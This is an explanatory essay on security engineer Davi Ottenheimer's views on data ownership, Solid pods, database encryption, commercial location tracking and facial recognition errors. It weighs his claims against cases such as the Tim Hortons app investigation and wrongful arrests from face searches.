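# Davi Ottenheimer on Surveillance, Privacy and Machine Learning

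## Ottenheimer's work and the technology he builds on

Davi Ottenheimer is a security engineer who has worked in computer security for about three decades. He writes the blog flyingpenguin and is vice president of trust and digital ethics at Inrupt, which sells software that lets people control data about themselves. His central claim is that machine learning becomes a means of surveillance when organisations hold data that he thinks belongs to the people who produced it. He wants to return control to those people using Solid, an open web protocol that stores a person's data separately from the applications that use it. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, started Solid.

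### Training and career

Ottenheimer came to the subject through the humanities as much as through engineering. According to his biography on flyingpenguin, he studied political science and philosophy at Macalester College, where he wrote an honours thesis on the ethics of military intervention. He then took a master's degree in international history at the London School of Economics, where he wrote about disinformation and asymmetric warfare. In *CHANGEMAKERS*, an interview with the organisation All Tech Is Human from about 2020, he recalled that he had applied to do political research but the school offered him a place in history instead. He studied the British officer Orde Wingate and the wartime campaign in Ethiopia, and was interested in how someone can take over a large system without really owning it.

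That training explains why he argues from historical cases rather than from the logs and exploits readers might expect of a security engineer. In the same interview he compared today's web platforms to the surveillance state of 1850s Austria, and Facebook's handling of data to American slave plantations. The comparisons show that he sees the issue as power over people rather than the secrecy of files. They are less reliable as history, and he stated as fact that a woman invented the cotton gin to end slavery. But Eli Whitney patented the gin in 1794, historians dispute how much Catharine Greene contributed to it, and neither is usually said to have intended to end slavery.

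Ottenheimer's first jobs were building control systems for a robotic telescope at the University of Iowa and repairing machines for a computer reseller in California. Later he worked on security at Yahoo, which held personal data on a scale few other companies had reached. He describes himself as the "dedicated paranoid" responsible for more than two billion users there. In 2006, the year he patented a PIN login for connected devices, only a little over a billion people were online, so if the figure dates from then, it presumably counts accounts or devices.

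### Encryption that shuts out the operator

Ottenheimer's work at MongoDB, a database company, bears most directly on his later argument. He set up and led a security team there in 2017. The company had a public problem because many customers had misconfigured their databases and left them exposed to the internet, and criminals were wiping or locking them and demanding ransom. Ottenheimer says he took the job on condition that he could also build end-to-end encryption into the product.

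He wanted it because most databases give the people who run them full access to the data. Kenn White, who worked on the encryption at MongoDB, calls this a central trust model in *Bringing Usable Crypto to 7 Million Developers*, in which system operators have full privileges over the information because they need them to do their jobs. Even if a company encrypts the disk and the network connection, the server still handles the data in readable form, so an administrator can read it, and so can anyone who steals the administrator's password.

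Client-side field-level encryption, which MongoDB released in 2019, moves encryption to the customer's side. "We don't want you to have to trust us," White told Duo. According to Duo's *MongoDB Moves Encryption Out of the Server*, the work is done by the driver, software that runs with the application rather than on the database server. When the application sends a query, the driver checks whether it touches any sensitive fields. If it does, the driver fetches the keys from a separate key manager and encrypts those fields before passing the query on. The server stores and returns those fields in encrypted form for the driver to decrypt, and whoever runs the database never has the keys.

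Ottenheimer later explained his motive to the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman in *16 Davi Ottenheimer, Inrupt*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet from about 2021. He had wanted people to be able to query and analyse data while keeping it protected from anybody running the service, because he felt this was "the core issue of the time".

MongoDB asked two outside specialists in designing and breaking encrypted search, Seny Kamara and Tarik Moataz, to analyse the feature, as Brown CS's *Kamara And Moataz Work With MongoDB To Analyze Its End-To-End Encryption* (2019) describes. The database cannot easily sort or search data it cannot read. MongoDB also acknowledges in its documentation, *CSFLE Features*, that an attacker who copies the disk and memory several times can learn how often each value occurs, even without learning the values. In a column of diagnoses, for example, the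 most frequent encrypted entry is probably the most common illness. MongoDB also did not design the feature to withstand an intruder who stays inside the system undetected for a long time.

Client-side encryption also leaves the data readable to the organisation that collected it, a limit that matters more for Ottenheimer's wider argument. MongoDB illustrates the feature with a fictional medical company that gives doctors software holding the keys and gives receptionists software without them. The patients get no keys. The encryption protects the company from its database supplier, and protects patients from the supplier's staff and from thieves, but the company can read everything it could read before. Solid is an attempt to address whether the organisation that collected the data should have it.

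### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually divide their subject into three properties, and Ottenheimer uses this division in nearly everything he has written about AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the official American definitions in 2004 in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*.

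Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. A receptionist who opens a patient's psychiatric notes without permission breaches it.

Integrity means nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the information, so people can rely on it as accurate and authentic. If someone alters a patient's recorded blood pressure, the doctor may prescribe the wrong drug, even though no secret has leaked.

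Availability means that people can access information when they need it. The criminals who locked MongoDB databases for ransom attacked availability, which they could do without reading any records.

A measure that secures one of these properties may do little for another. Field-level encryption, for example, mainly protects confidentiality. An intruder who cannot read an encrypted record can still delete it, which is why Ottenheimer told Duo that administrators still had to protect their servers. In his more recent work with the security writer Bruce Schneier, he has emphasized integrity, which they think AI systems need most.

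### How Solid works

Schneier also brought Ottenheimer to his present employer, Inrupt, which Berners-Lee founded with the technology executive John Bruce in 2017. Schneier joined in the summer of 2019 as chief of security architecture and then asked Ottenheimer to join too. Ottenheimer still held his post in 2025. *Data Integrity* (2025), a company article from April, gives his title, and Inrupt's *Press & events* lists him under the same title next to an essay that he and Schneier published in August.

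If a clinic wants to see the readings from a patient's fitness tracker today, it would normally have to deal with the tracker's manufacturer, which holds them. Under Solid, the tracker writes the readings to the patient's pod, a personal online data store whose owner decides which people and applications may read or write what. The patient also has a WebID, a web address that identifies a person or other agent so that others can grant it permissions. Software can have one too. *Solid Protocol*, the technical specification edited by Capadisli, Berners-Lee and Kjernsmo, counts people, organisations and programs as agents.

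The clinic's application must now request access to the patient's readings. Inrupt's *Access Requests and Grants* describes how this works in its version of the system. The application sends a request that specifies the data it wants, the purpose, and whether it wants to read, write, or append (add information without being able to remove any). The patient grants or refuses the request, and the server records the decision. If the patient agrees, the application fetches the readings over the ordinary web, and the server checks the permission each time. The permission ends on its expiry date, or earlier if the patient withdraws it.

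By default, permission to access a folder covers everything inside it, which a patient may never notice. A patient who means to share only a step count, but approves access to a folder called "health", may share much more unless the request excludes the rest.

Ottenheimer's favourite illustration is a game of chess. Two people play through an application, and each player's pod stores only that player's moves. If they tire of the application, they can install another, which reads the moves from both pods and continues the game or replays it from the start. An ordinary website would store the game in the company's database, so the players would have to abandon it if they left the company.

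The example shows the separation of data from applications, which works well here. But the separation also creates a problem that Ottenheimer did not raise with Zuckerman. A chess game consists of both players' moves, so if one player withdraws access, the other is left with half a game that no application can replay. Data that two people make together does not split cleanly into two pods. Zuckerman pressed a similar point about musicians who record a song together, each with a track in a separate pod. Ottenheimer answered that courts would have to settle who owns what, and that the technology could at least represent people as separate or together.

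Solid also separates identity from the application. Ottenheimer argues that a person who signs in everywhere with a Google account has made Google the centre of their identity. He would rather treat such an account like a driving licence, acquired for one purpose. He gave Zuckerman the example of a shopper who looks at pink couches and then sees offers of pink chairs. The shopper could correct what the shop infers about them by recording in the pod that the couch was for a parent. Ottenheimer calls this a right to be understood.

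Withdrawing access stops the application from reading the pod again, but it does not delete what the application has already copied to the clinic's computers. When Schneier (2020) announced his move in *Inrupt, Tim Berners-Lee's Solid, and Me*, a reader objected that companies with access could keep the data and sell it on, as they do now. Schneier replied, "It does not solve that problem at all." Ottenheimer has called Solid an "off button" for big data, but this is accurate only for future access.

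Schneier expects most people to have a company run their pod, as they do with email, and to move the pod elsewhere if they dislike the service. Ottenheimer expects much the same. But a pod relies on its server to enforce the owner's permissions, and the Solid Protocol does not require encryption that would keep the server's operator from reading the contents. Ottenheimer's team at MongoDB set out to remove the same weakness. A pod provider could add such encryption or run the pod on hardware designed to shut the operator out.

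Solid's supporters tend to overstate its standing as a standard. In *Data Wallets Using the Solid Protocol* (2024), Schneier called it a standard of the W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops the web's technical standards. The trade publication Datanami used the phrase "W3C-sanctioned" in *Berners-Lee Startup Seeks Disruption of the Current Web 2.0 Big Data Paradigm* (2023), an article based on an interview with Ottenheimer. But the draft that Capadisli and colleagues edit carries a notice that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the way to becoming one. Solid has a looser connection to the consortium, through the W3C community group that develops it. The W3C does have a protocol with almost the same purpose on its standards track, which Wright and Bremer describe in *Linked Web Storage Protocol 1.0* (2026), but the version of 23 November 2026 is still a working draft.

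### Commercial interest and kinds of writing

Inrupt sells this technology, so Ottenheimer has a commercial interest in the remedy he recommends. Solid is open, and anyone may build on it without paying Inrupt. Schneier has compared the company to Red Hat, which built its business on selling and supporting the free Linux operating system. Inrupt's products include wallet infrastructure for large organisations, and its customers are mostly institutions rather than the individuals whose control over data it promotes. When Zuckerman asked why the company had started with bodies as large as Britain's National Health Service and the Indian railways, Ottenheimer said that going through them would reach a billion people far faster than signing them up one by one. He also advises Anjuna Security, which works on confidential computing, a way of using hardware to shield data while a machine processes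 it.

None of this makes him wrong. He was building tools to keep operators away from data before he joined Inrupt, so the job looks more like a result of his convictions than their cause. But his statements about how well Solid performs need support from someone without a stake in it. For instance, he was speaking as a seller when he told Datanami that the pod model is "inherently high performance, high scale, and high quality".

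Ottenheimer's blog, which he has kept since December 1995 without advertisements or trackers, is the fullest record of his opinions. It is often polemical and no editor checks it, so it is good evidence of what he thinks but weaker evidence of what happened. His interviews call for similar caution. He told Zuckerman, without offering evidence, that WhatsApp could "flip a switch" and read messages it describes as end-to-end encrypted, but WhatsApp's published design leaves the keys with the people in the conversation. He has also spoken at industry events for years. RSA Conference, one of the largest, lists presentations in 2017, 2019 and 2021 on its speaker page, *Davi Ottenheimer*.

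Ottenheimer's essays with Schneier are more measured. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* appeared in Communications of the ACM in March 2025, and *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* in IEEE Spectrum in August 2025. Both magazines have editors, but both men work for Inrupt, and the first essay presents Solid as a fundamental shift in data ownership and calls it a W3C protocol. Inrupt then promoted that essay in its own article. The two also published *The Return to Identity-First Architecture*, a case for Solid, on Inrupt's blog in July 2025, according to Schneier's website, Schneier on Security.

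## Large-scale data collection and who owns the data

Most of Ottenheimer's examples of surveillance start with something ordinary, such as a fitness tracker, a car or a furniture shop. A device or application records what somebody does. The organisation that runs it keeps the record, combines it with others, infers something about the person and acts on the inference. Ottenheimer thinks the mistake comes early, when the organisation starts to treat the record as its own property.

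Webloc, a product that police use to locate phones, follows this whole sequence. Cobwebs Technologies developed it, and its successor Penlink now sells it. The research group Citizen Lab, in *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), found that it monitors hundreds of millions of people through data that its maker buys from consumer apps and digital advertising. The apps include weather, gaming, email and religious ones, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Another Way Police Are Locating People from Their Smartphones*. An officer can pick a place and time on a map and see the phones that were there. The system can also trace a phone's movements over the past 12 months, with hourly updates.

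People who give a weather app their location for a local forecast have probably never heard of Penlink. Anyone with a large enough collection of location data can look up which phones were outside a church on a given evening without using machine learning. That supports Ottenheimer's emphasis on who holds the data, though it also means the danger is older and broader than AI.

### Students' footsteps and students' papers

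Ottenheimer explained his view of data ownership to Zuckerman on Reimagining the Internet with the example of a school that uses trackers such as Fitbits to record its students running around a basketball court and plans to make money from the data. He said he had seen discussions of this kind but named no school, so the example doesn't show how common the practice is.

Ottenheimer compared data from a tracker to a student's paper. A student may write the paper with a pen, a typewriter or a computer, and the school doesn't claim the right to sell it just because a machine was involved. He asked why a tracker should be different, since it also only augments what a person does. He would have the data on each footstep belong to the person who took it. He thinks this is the natural view and that people have grown used to the opposite one, much as they grew used to the QWERTY keyboard.

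The comparison shows that supplying a tool doesn't make the supplier the owner of what people produce with it, but it is less helpful as a guide to the law. Copyright protects a paper because the student composed it. A step count is a fact, which American copyright doesn't cover, so the student would need a different rule to claim ownership of it.

Ownership might also protect the student less than Ottenheimer hopes, because owners can sell. A school could make the transfer of tracker data a condition of joining the team, and a sixteen-year-old who wants to play will probably sign. A privacy law can forbid a use of data even when the person has agreed to it. If the objection is that a school shouldn't profit from children's exercise, a ban on the sale would address that more directly than a property right.

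### The black box in a wrecked car

Ottenheimer gave the example of a car's "black box", which records sensor data from around the time of a crash. He described cases in which police took the recorder from a wreck a year later and used its data to contradict the driver about when they had braked. The judge called the data public because anyone can see a brake light. Ottenheimer objected that the court treated a record from a junkyard as though somebody had just looked at the car.

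He didn't name a case, but his description closely resembles *People v. Diaz*. A California appeals court held in 2013 that a driver had no reasonable expectation of privacy in her speed and braking, because other people on the road could observe both. But in *State v. Worsham* (2017), a Florida appeals court held that police needed a warrant to download such data from an impounded car.

His objection has some merit because a bystander who notices a brake light doesn't keep a precise, timed record of it. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records, even though passers-by could have seen many of the person's movements.

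Congress also settled part of the ownership question with the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, under which the recorder's data belongs to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. This is close to what Ottenheimer wants, but if somebody borrows a friend's car, the data from their driving belongs to the friend. A court can still authorise the police to retrieve the data, whoever owns it.

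Ottenheimer also complained that courts treat the recorder's data as irrefutable. This concerns the integrity of the data, which is a separate issue from privacy. Even when police obtain a record lawfully, they may still have to show that the sensor worked and that nobody altered the data during a year in a junkyard. He gave no example of a court relying on inaccurate recorder data.

### From a right to delete to a right to be understood

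In the pink couch example, the record is accurate, but the shop wrongly infers whose taste it shows. Deleting the record would stop the offers of pink chairs, but the shop would also lose everything it had correctly learned. Ottenheimer therefore wants to move from a right to delete to a "right to be understood", which would let the shopper keep the history and explain it.

He connects this right to the different roles people have. The same person may be a citizen, a forward on a soccer team and a volunteer, and could show different data to the people they meet in each role. Zuckerman compared the idea to Doc Searls's work on vendor relationship management, in which customers manage their dealings with companies instead of leaving that to the companies. Ottenheimer would still allow deletion. He said a scholar might keep every chat forever, while somebody else might want no record at all.

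One difficulty is that the shopper has to disclose more to be understood. To get rid of the pink chairs, they tell the shop that their father likes pink, which he hasn't agreed to share. People who value privacy most may prefer to leave the shop's mistake uncorrected.

The right also works better for tastes than for facts. A shopper knows best whether they like pink, but a lender can't take a borrower's word for which loans they have repaid without checking. A borrower with a false debt on file needs evidence and someone with a duty to examine it. European data protection law already gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but it is less clear how this applies to a company's guesses about them.

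An uncorrected record can do much more harm when the police act on it. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) describes how police used Flock's licence plate cameras to track a writer, whom they arrested by mistake. The plates allegedly stolen from a Los Angeles dealer read 34 03 DTM, while the Range Rover's read 34 10 DTM. Whoever entered the stolen plate into Flock's system recorded only 34 DTM, leaving out the small middle digits. Flock's software also missed the small digits on the Range Rover's plate, so the system matched two different plates.

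The shopper can see the pink chairs and guess what the shop has concluded, but the writer had no such warning and could not edit the police report that contained the error. A right to be understood would help in such a case only if police checked the record with a person before acting on it, or at least looked at the whole license plate.

### Data that several people produce

Zuckerman accepted much of the basketball example but objected that the other players might also have some claim to data about a game they all played, as might whoever provides the court and the hoops. He found the question even harder for a band that adds an AI saxophonist to three human musicians.

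Ottenheimer agreed. He said that the school might own the data from a sensor in the court, while the student might own the data from a sensor they wear, so ownership depends a lot on how somebody collects the data. He compared this to photography, where the owner of a building may object to a picture that the photographer thinks anyone may take. He said that soldiers abroad have confronted him over his photographs, and that he kept the camera but deleted the images. He also mentioned couples who share everything and then divorce. He again left ownership to each society's courts, and asked only that technology be able to represent both separate and joint claims, which he thinks it can't do today.

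This concession weakens his original principle. If every footstep belongs to the person who took it, it shouldn't matter whether the sensor is on the student's wrist or under the floor. If it does matter, a school that wants to sell the data can replace the trackers with floor sensors. The same reasoning would give a license plate reader's records to whoever operates the camera and leave the driver with no claim to them. Much of the surveillance that worries Ottenheimer uses equipment that the people being watched neither own nor carry.

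Ottenheimer is right that engineers shouldn't build one society's answer into the software. But the software needs a default before a court has ruled, and since most disputes never reach a court, the default will in practice be the rule for most people. Somebody must decide whether one former spouse can delete the couple's photographs, or whether one player can stop nine others from sharing the statistics of a game. Ottenheimer didn't say what the default should be or who should set it.

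### The claim about WhatsApp

Ottenheimer's distrust of operators also led him to claim, without support, that WhatsApp can flip a switch and read encrypted messages. He described the switch as a third-party key with which the company can encrypt everything, and called this one of the biggest crimes.

In WhatsApp's published design, each device creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to WhatsApp's server. The sender's device fetches the recipient's public key and uses it to set up encryption that only the recipient's private key can undo. To read the messages, WhatsApp would have to make the sender's device also encrypt them for a key the company holds, and the design includes no such key.

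WhatsApp writes the application and runs the server that distributes the keys, so it could in principle try to change the system. Users can detect a substituted key by comparing security codes, but this protects only those who do it, and they still have to trust the application that displays the code. So it is reasonable to say that users depend on the company's honesty. Ottenheimer went further and said that the switch already exists.

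Outside researchers have found a weakness that slightly resembles his description. Rösler, Mainka and Schwenk, cryptographers at Ruhr University Bochum, showed in 2018 that whoever controlled WhatsApp's servers could add a member to a group chat without an administrator's permission. The new member could read later messages but not earlier ones, and the app notified the group of the addition. The flaw was serious but did not provide a hidden key to everybody's messages.

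Ottenheimer also said that messages end up in storage where others can look at them. That was a fair criticism of WhatsApp's cloud backups, which had no end-to-end encryption until the company began to offer it as an option in late 2021. But those backups are copies that users chose to store with Apple or Google, and they don't support the claim about a third key.

### The Tim Hortons app

The evidence that an ordinary service became a tracking system is much better for Tim Hortons, the Canadian coffee chain. When its app launched in 2017, it used a customer's location only to find the nearest restaurant and kept no record of it. In May 2019 the company added software from Radar, an American firm. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into location tracking by the Tim Hortons App* (2022) established that the app then collected the phone's coordinates as often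 as every few minutes, even when the app was closed. Radar used the coordinates to infer where customers lived and worked, when they were travelling, and when they visited a competitor. The app had about 1.6 million active users in July 2020.

A National Post journalist exposed the practice by using his legal right to request his data. The company had recorded his position more than 2,700 times in under five months, including while he was on holiday in Europe and North Africa. Yet Android users had seen a request to share their location "while you are using the app", and the company's FAQ also said it used location only when the app was open.

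Tim Hortons collected all this to target advertisements, but then changed its priorities and never used the data for that purpose. Although it had drawn inferences about individuals, it ran only a few analyses of grouped data, such as how many customers were switching to competitors and how the pandemic moved business from downtown to the suburbs.

The federal commissioner and three provincial ones still found that the company had broken the law. They held that it had no legitimate need for so much sensitive data, and that the loss of privacy was out of proportion to any benefit from better coffee promotions. They also held that consent couldn't make an inappropriate purpose acceptable, and that customers' consent was invalid anyway because the company had misled them. Jill Clayton, Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, made the same criticism of the consent in her office's *Tim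 Hortons App Violated Privacy Laws in Collection of ‘Vast Amounts’*. The commissioners also criticised the contract with Radar because its vague wording could have let Radar use the data for its own business, though they accepted that Radar hadn't done so.

These findings support Ottenheimer's view that collection itself can be the harm. The commissioners reached them by asking whether the purpose was appropriate and the consent was valid, without deciding who owned the coordinates. That was enough to get Tim Hortons to agree to delete the data. The company had already stopped collecting location data for advertising in August 2020, after the investigation began.

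Ottenheimer wrote about the Tim Hortons app on 19 November 2026, in a flyingpenguin post titled "Israel's Unit 8200 Veterans' Firm Found Inside Tim Hortons App". Two days earlier, the advocacy group Canadians for Justice and Peace in the Middle East (CJPME) had made the same connection in a press release, *Revealed* (2026). CJPME said the app sends sensitive user data to Forter, a company whose founders served in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The Canadian broadcaster CBC had already reported on the data without naming the recipient, and CJPME said it got the name from the University of Calgary researcher behind that report.

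The new allegation concerns a different supplier and rests on much less public evidence. The commissioners had examined the app's source code and the companies' internal records. CJPME relied on one researcher's findings and doesn't specify in its release which data Forter receives, though it quotes experts who told CBC that the amount "seems quite excessive". It also offers no evidence that any of the data reached the Israeli military. The founders' service in Unit 8200 may be a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show what the company does with customers' details.

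Forter sells fraud prevention, which gives Tim Hortons a more plausible reason to share data than the advertising it never carried out. A shop may need some information about a customer's phone to detect a stolen credit card. By the standard the commissioners applied in 2022, Tim Hortons would have to show that it needs to send Forter each kind of data and that it has clearly told customers what it shares, regardless of who founded Forter.

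## Facial recognition and the errors of learned classifiers

Ottenheimer's views on facial recognition are hard to find, although it seems an obvious target for him. It lets anyone with a large collection of photographs work out who appears in a new one, and people can't leave their faces at home as they can their phones. No post of his has been found on police face searches, the search company Clearview AI, or facial recognition in home cameras, cars and glasses. The evidence consists of slides from talks he gave between 2016 and 2020, in which faces are one example among many.

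### How a computer compares faces

A modern facial recognition system uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how developers train the network on pairs of photographs. The training procedure adjusts the numbers so that two photographs of the same person score as more similar and photographs of different people score as less similar. Eventually the network can turn any face, even one it has never processed before, into a list of numbers that changes little with lighting or angle but differs from person to person.

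To compare two lists, the system treats each as a set of coordinates and measures the distance between them. A short distance means a high similarity score, and the system declares a match if the score passes a threshold someone has chosen. The system may also display a confidence level, but this isn't necessarily the probability that the match is right.

A phone makes one such comparison, between the face in front of it and its owner's. Police usually want a one-to-many search, which compares one face image with a database to identify the person. The database may hold mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures from the internet. Clearview copied its pictures from employment sites, news sites, social networks and the payment app Venmo. Moritz College of Law (2023) put the collection at over 40 billion images, and the company now claims more than 70 billion.

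### A search of a million faces

Suppose police search for a burglar among 1,000,000 stored faces, one for each person, and the system wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. The burglar isn't in the database. The expected number of false matches is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

The system is right in 99.999% of its comparisons, but if the burglar is not in the database, every name it gives the police is wrong. If he is in the database and the system finds him, he is one of about eleven candidates.

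At a stricter threshold of one false match in 10 million comparisons, the same search would produce a false match only about one time in ten, but the system would miss more of the people it should find. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues in *Face Recognition* that the right balance depends on the consequences of a mistake. A phone's owner can put up with a few failed attempts to unlock it, but if a mistake could send an innocent person to jail, EFF wants as few false matches as possible.

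According to POGO's *Key Facts About Face Recognition for Policymaking*, some police departments set their systems to return candidates for every search, however low the confidence. When the culprit isn't in the database, such a search gives detectives only innocent people, who will look like the culprit because the system picks the most similar faces it has.

POGO, a government watchdog group, also quotes Clearview's assurance that "you will almost never get a false positive". At the illustrative rate, a search of 70 billion images would produce 700,000 false positives. The rate would have to be 70,000 times lower to produce only ten.

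A low false-match rate is possible, at least with a small watchlist. In February 2026 the UK Border Force scanned thousands of ferry passengers between Dublin and Holyhead against a list of 6,535 people, as Timilehin Ojo describes in *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*. One false match per 100,000 comparisons would have meant about 65 false alarms for every thousand passengers, but the trial produced no matches. That result doesn't show whether the system missed anyone on the list.

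### The image examples of 2016

Ottenheimer gave the keynote of a machine learning track at BSidesLV, a security conference in Las Vegas, on 3 August 2016. In his abstract, *2016 BSidesLV Ground Truth Keynote*, he warned that people who hand decisions to machines without safety controls will "simply repeat avoidable disasters". The longest example in his *Great Disasters of Machine Learning* (2016) is a fatal Tesla crash, but several slides deal with images of people.

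One shows a face detection program failing with the message "0 face detected". Another links to tweets about Google Photos, which labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Google promised to fix this, but by 2023 both Google and Apple had simply disabled gorilla recognition in their photo apps, according to the OECD's *Google and Apple AI Photo Apps Fail to Address Racial Bias* (2023).

He used both examples again that November in *Pwning Machine Learning (ML) for Fun and Profit*, a talk at Kiwicon, a hacker conference in New Zealand. He also added two slides titled "Professional" and "Unprofessional". They probably refer to a complaint earlier that year about Google's image search, which returned mostly white women for professional hairstyles and mostly Black women for unprofessional ones.

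The first program failed to find a face, Google Photos put a face in the wrong category, and the image search reproduced a prejudice in the pages it indexed. These cases show that a learned classifier can fail badly on people its makers didn't have in mind. None of them is a false match, so they aren't evidence of how often a police search returns the wrong person.

Ottenheimer also objected that almost anyone could now build such a system without understanding it. He linked to a face recognition tutorial by the programmer Adam Geitgey and quoted "we have no idea [how it works]". Ottenheimer added the words in brackets, which change the meaning. Geitgey explained at length how the method works, but had no idea which parts of the face the network's 128 numbers measure. That is still a reasonable worry, because a suspect can't dispute a measurement if nobody knows what it measures.

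Ottenheimer's best example is a program that labels the parts of a street scene rather than faces. The researchers in Britain who built it reported that it got more than 90% of pixels right. Ottenheimer showed it failing on a road in a former British colony, which must be Botswana, given the independence date on his slide. One picture can't establish an error rate, but it illustrates that an accuracy figure holds only for conditions like those of the test, and that limit matters a great deal for police searches.

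As a remedy, he proposed a "reflective (due) process" in which the people who run an algorithm accept feedback, look for discrimination and admit that the algorithm may be inadequate. He also wanted to hold its owner, or "algowner", accountable.

### Angola and exploding boilers

The slides of his next BSidesLV talk, *Hidden Hot Battle Lessons of Cold War* (2017), show some machine failures, including Tesla's Autopilot and a Knightscope security robot, but nothing about facial recognition, and his Cold War examples are of human error. The main one is Angola in 1975, where American foreign service analysts saw a domestic contest over self-rule with no real threat to US security. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, dismissed their view and chose a cheap covert intervention. Ottenheimer described this as closing the "learning model", and gave the result as 27 years of civil war and 500,000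 dead.

Ottenheimer gives Kissinger too much responsibility for the war in Angola. Three Angolan movements were already competing for power, and Cuba, South Africa and the Soviet Union all took part in the war. The case is also an awkward example of Ottenheimer's stated theme, data "robustness", because by his own account the analysts' information was good and Kissinger ignored it.

In *Breaking Bad AI*, a talk at the RSA Conference on 25 February 2020, Ottenheimer divided failures into two classes. He said that owners of systems that are merely "breaking" can replace or adjust a part and carry on, while owners of systems that are "breaking bad" should stop and build "standards of trust" before they continue. His example of the second class was the 1905 boiler explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory in Massachusetts. Within two years the state had passed strict safety laws over manufacturers'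 objections.

The distinction is useful because companies tend to treat every failure as repairable. Ottenheimer proposed judging an AI product by whether it is safe, whether it is moral, whether its mistakes are reversible, and whether people can switch it off without loss. A wrong arrest, unlike a wrong film recommendation, is not easily reversed.

He was less careful with numbers. On one slide, he suggested that banks might settle for 90% in fraud detection, but that 99% could be the more benevolent test for "human-recognition systems". He could have meant recognising which person someone is or recognising that something is a person, because the previous slide shows a network learning to define a face and the next is about driverless cars that fail to recognise disabled people. The 99% test is too weak for either task. A car that missed one pedestrian in a hundred would be dangerous, and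 in a search of a million faces, a 1% false match rate would produce 10,000 false matches.

Ottenheimer comes closest to stating a view on face data in the same talk, where he called Google a "data body" snatching engine and quoted a New York Daily News report on how it had gathered faces for its Pixel phones. Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019) reports that Google allegedly sent contractors to several cities to scan faces in return for $5 gift cards, told them to prioritise people with dark skin, and encouraged them to approach homeless people, who were less likely to ask questions.

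Google wanted those scans to improve its software for dark-skinned users. More varied training data is a standard way to reduce bias, so an engineer who takes the complaint about errors seriously has a reason to collect more faces from the groups the system serves worst. Ottenheimer criticised both the errors and the collection, but he didn't address in the slides how a developer should fix the errors without that kind of collection. A developer could start by paying volunteers properly and telling them the truth.

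He also cited *AI, Ain't I A Woman?*, a 2018 work by the researcher Joy Buolamwini, whose Gender Shades study had tested how well commercial software classifies gender. Harvard's *Racial discrimination face recognition technology* summarises a later audit, in which errors on Black women had fallen but Amazon's Rekognition still got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 31% of the time. Like Gender Shades, the audit measured classification. A test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in which Rekognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots, is better evidence of errors in identification.

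Google responded to the problem in 2020 by dropping gender labels from one of its image tools, saying that nobody can infer gender from appearance alone. Ottenheimer objected to this too, calling it "ceasing to affirm identity" and setting it beside a passage from Hannah Arendt about the victims of the Nazis. The comparison is far-fetched, and his objection is hard to reconcile with his own advice to stop when a system can't be trusted.

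### Wrongful arrests

Evidence of false matches in police use of facial recognition has grown a good deal since those talks. In 2020 police arrested Christopher Gatlin for a brutal assault after a system returned him as a possible match for a grainy picture of a man in a hood. He spent 17 months in jail for a crime he hadn't committed. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the surveillance footage was not.

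Published counts of such arrests differ. The Washington Post had confirmed eight by January 2025, seven of them of Black people, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025). Later that year, ZME Science's *NYC man was jailed for days because of a blurry CCTV image* gave a figure of at least ten, based on media reports. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine as of March 2026, while the ACLU had listed fourteen by April.

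The counts probably differ partly because their compilers include different kinds of cases and require different amounts of confirmation. New cases can't fully explain the differences, since the March 2026 figure is lower than one from 2025. The fourteenth person on the ACLU's list, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over a bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Ojo notes that a bank investigator ran the face search and passed her name to the police. A list limited to searches run by police would leave her out.

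All the counts are minimums, because defendants may never learn that police used facial recognition. Khari Johnson reports in *The Hidden Role of Facial Recognition Tech in Many Arrests* that police and prosecutors in most of the United States don't have to disclose it. Fourteen cases are also not enough to calculate an error rate, because New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests from face searches in the first five years, and nobody knows how many of those people were innocent.

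The cases show how a false match becomes an arrest. In the eight the Post examined, police failed to check alibis in six and to collect key evidence in five. Some officers described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". At least seven people on the ACLU's list ended up in photo lineups because a system had flagged them. The system picks people who look like the culprit, so a witness who then chooses the flagged person may well be repeating its mistake rather than confirming the match. The ACLU of Georgia, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, calls this tainting the investigation.

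Ottenheimer's Angolan story fits better here than it did for machine learning, because the officers who arrested Woodruff, like Kissinger, had good evidence in front of them and preferred the answer they already had. But having a person check matches isn't enough, because the software is often better than people at comparing faces and makes its mistakes on hard pictures, which people also get wrong. Georgetown Law's *A Forensic Without the Science* warns that human and machine errors can compound each other. An alibi is a better check because it doesn't depend on the picture.

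### Rite Aid and the official accuracy figures

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Staff confronted customers over false matches, threw some out and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. They noted that false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and that the company had introduced the technology without proper safeguards.

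This is close to what Ottenheimer had recommended for a system that is becoming harmful. A better algorithm would have fixed only part of the problem, since Rite Aid also used poor photographs, trained its staff badly and put the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods.

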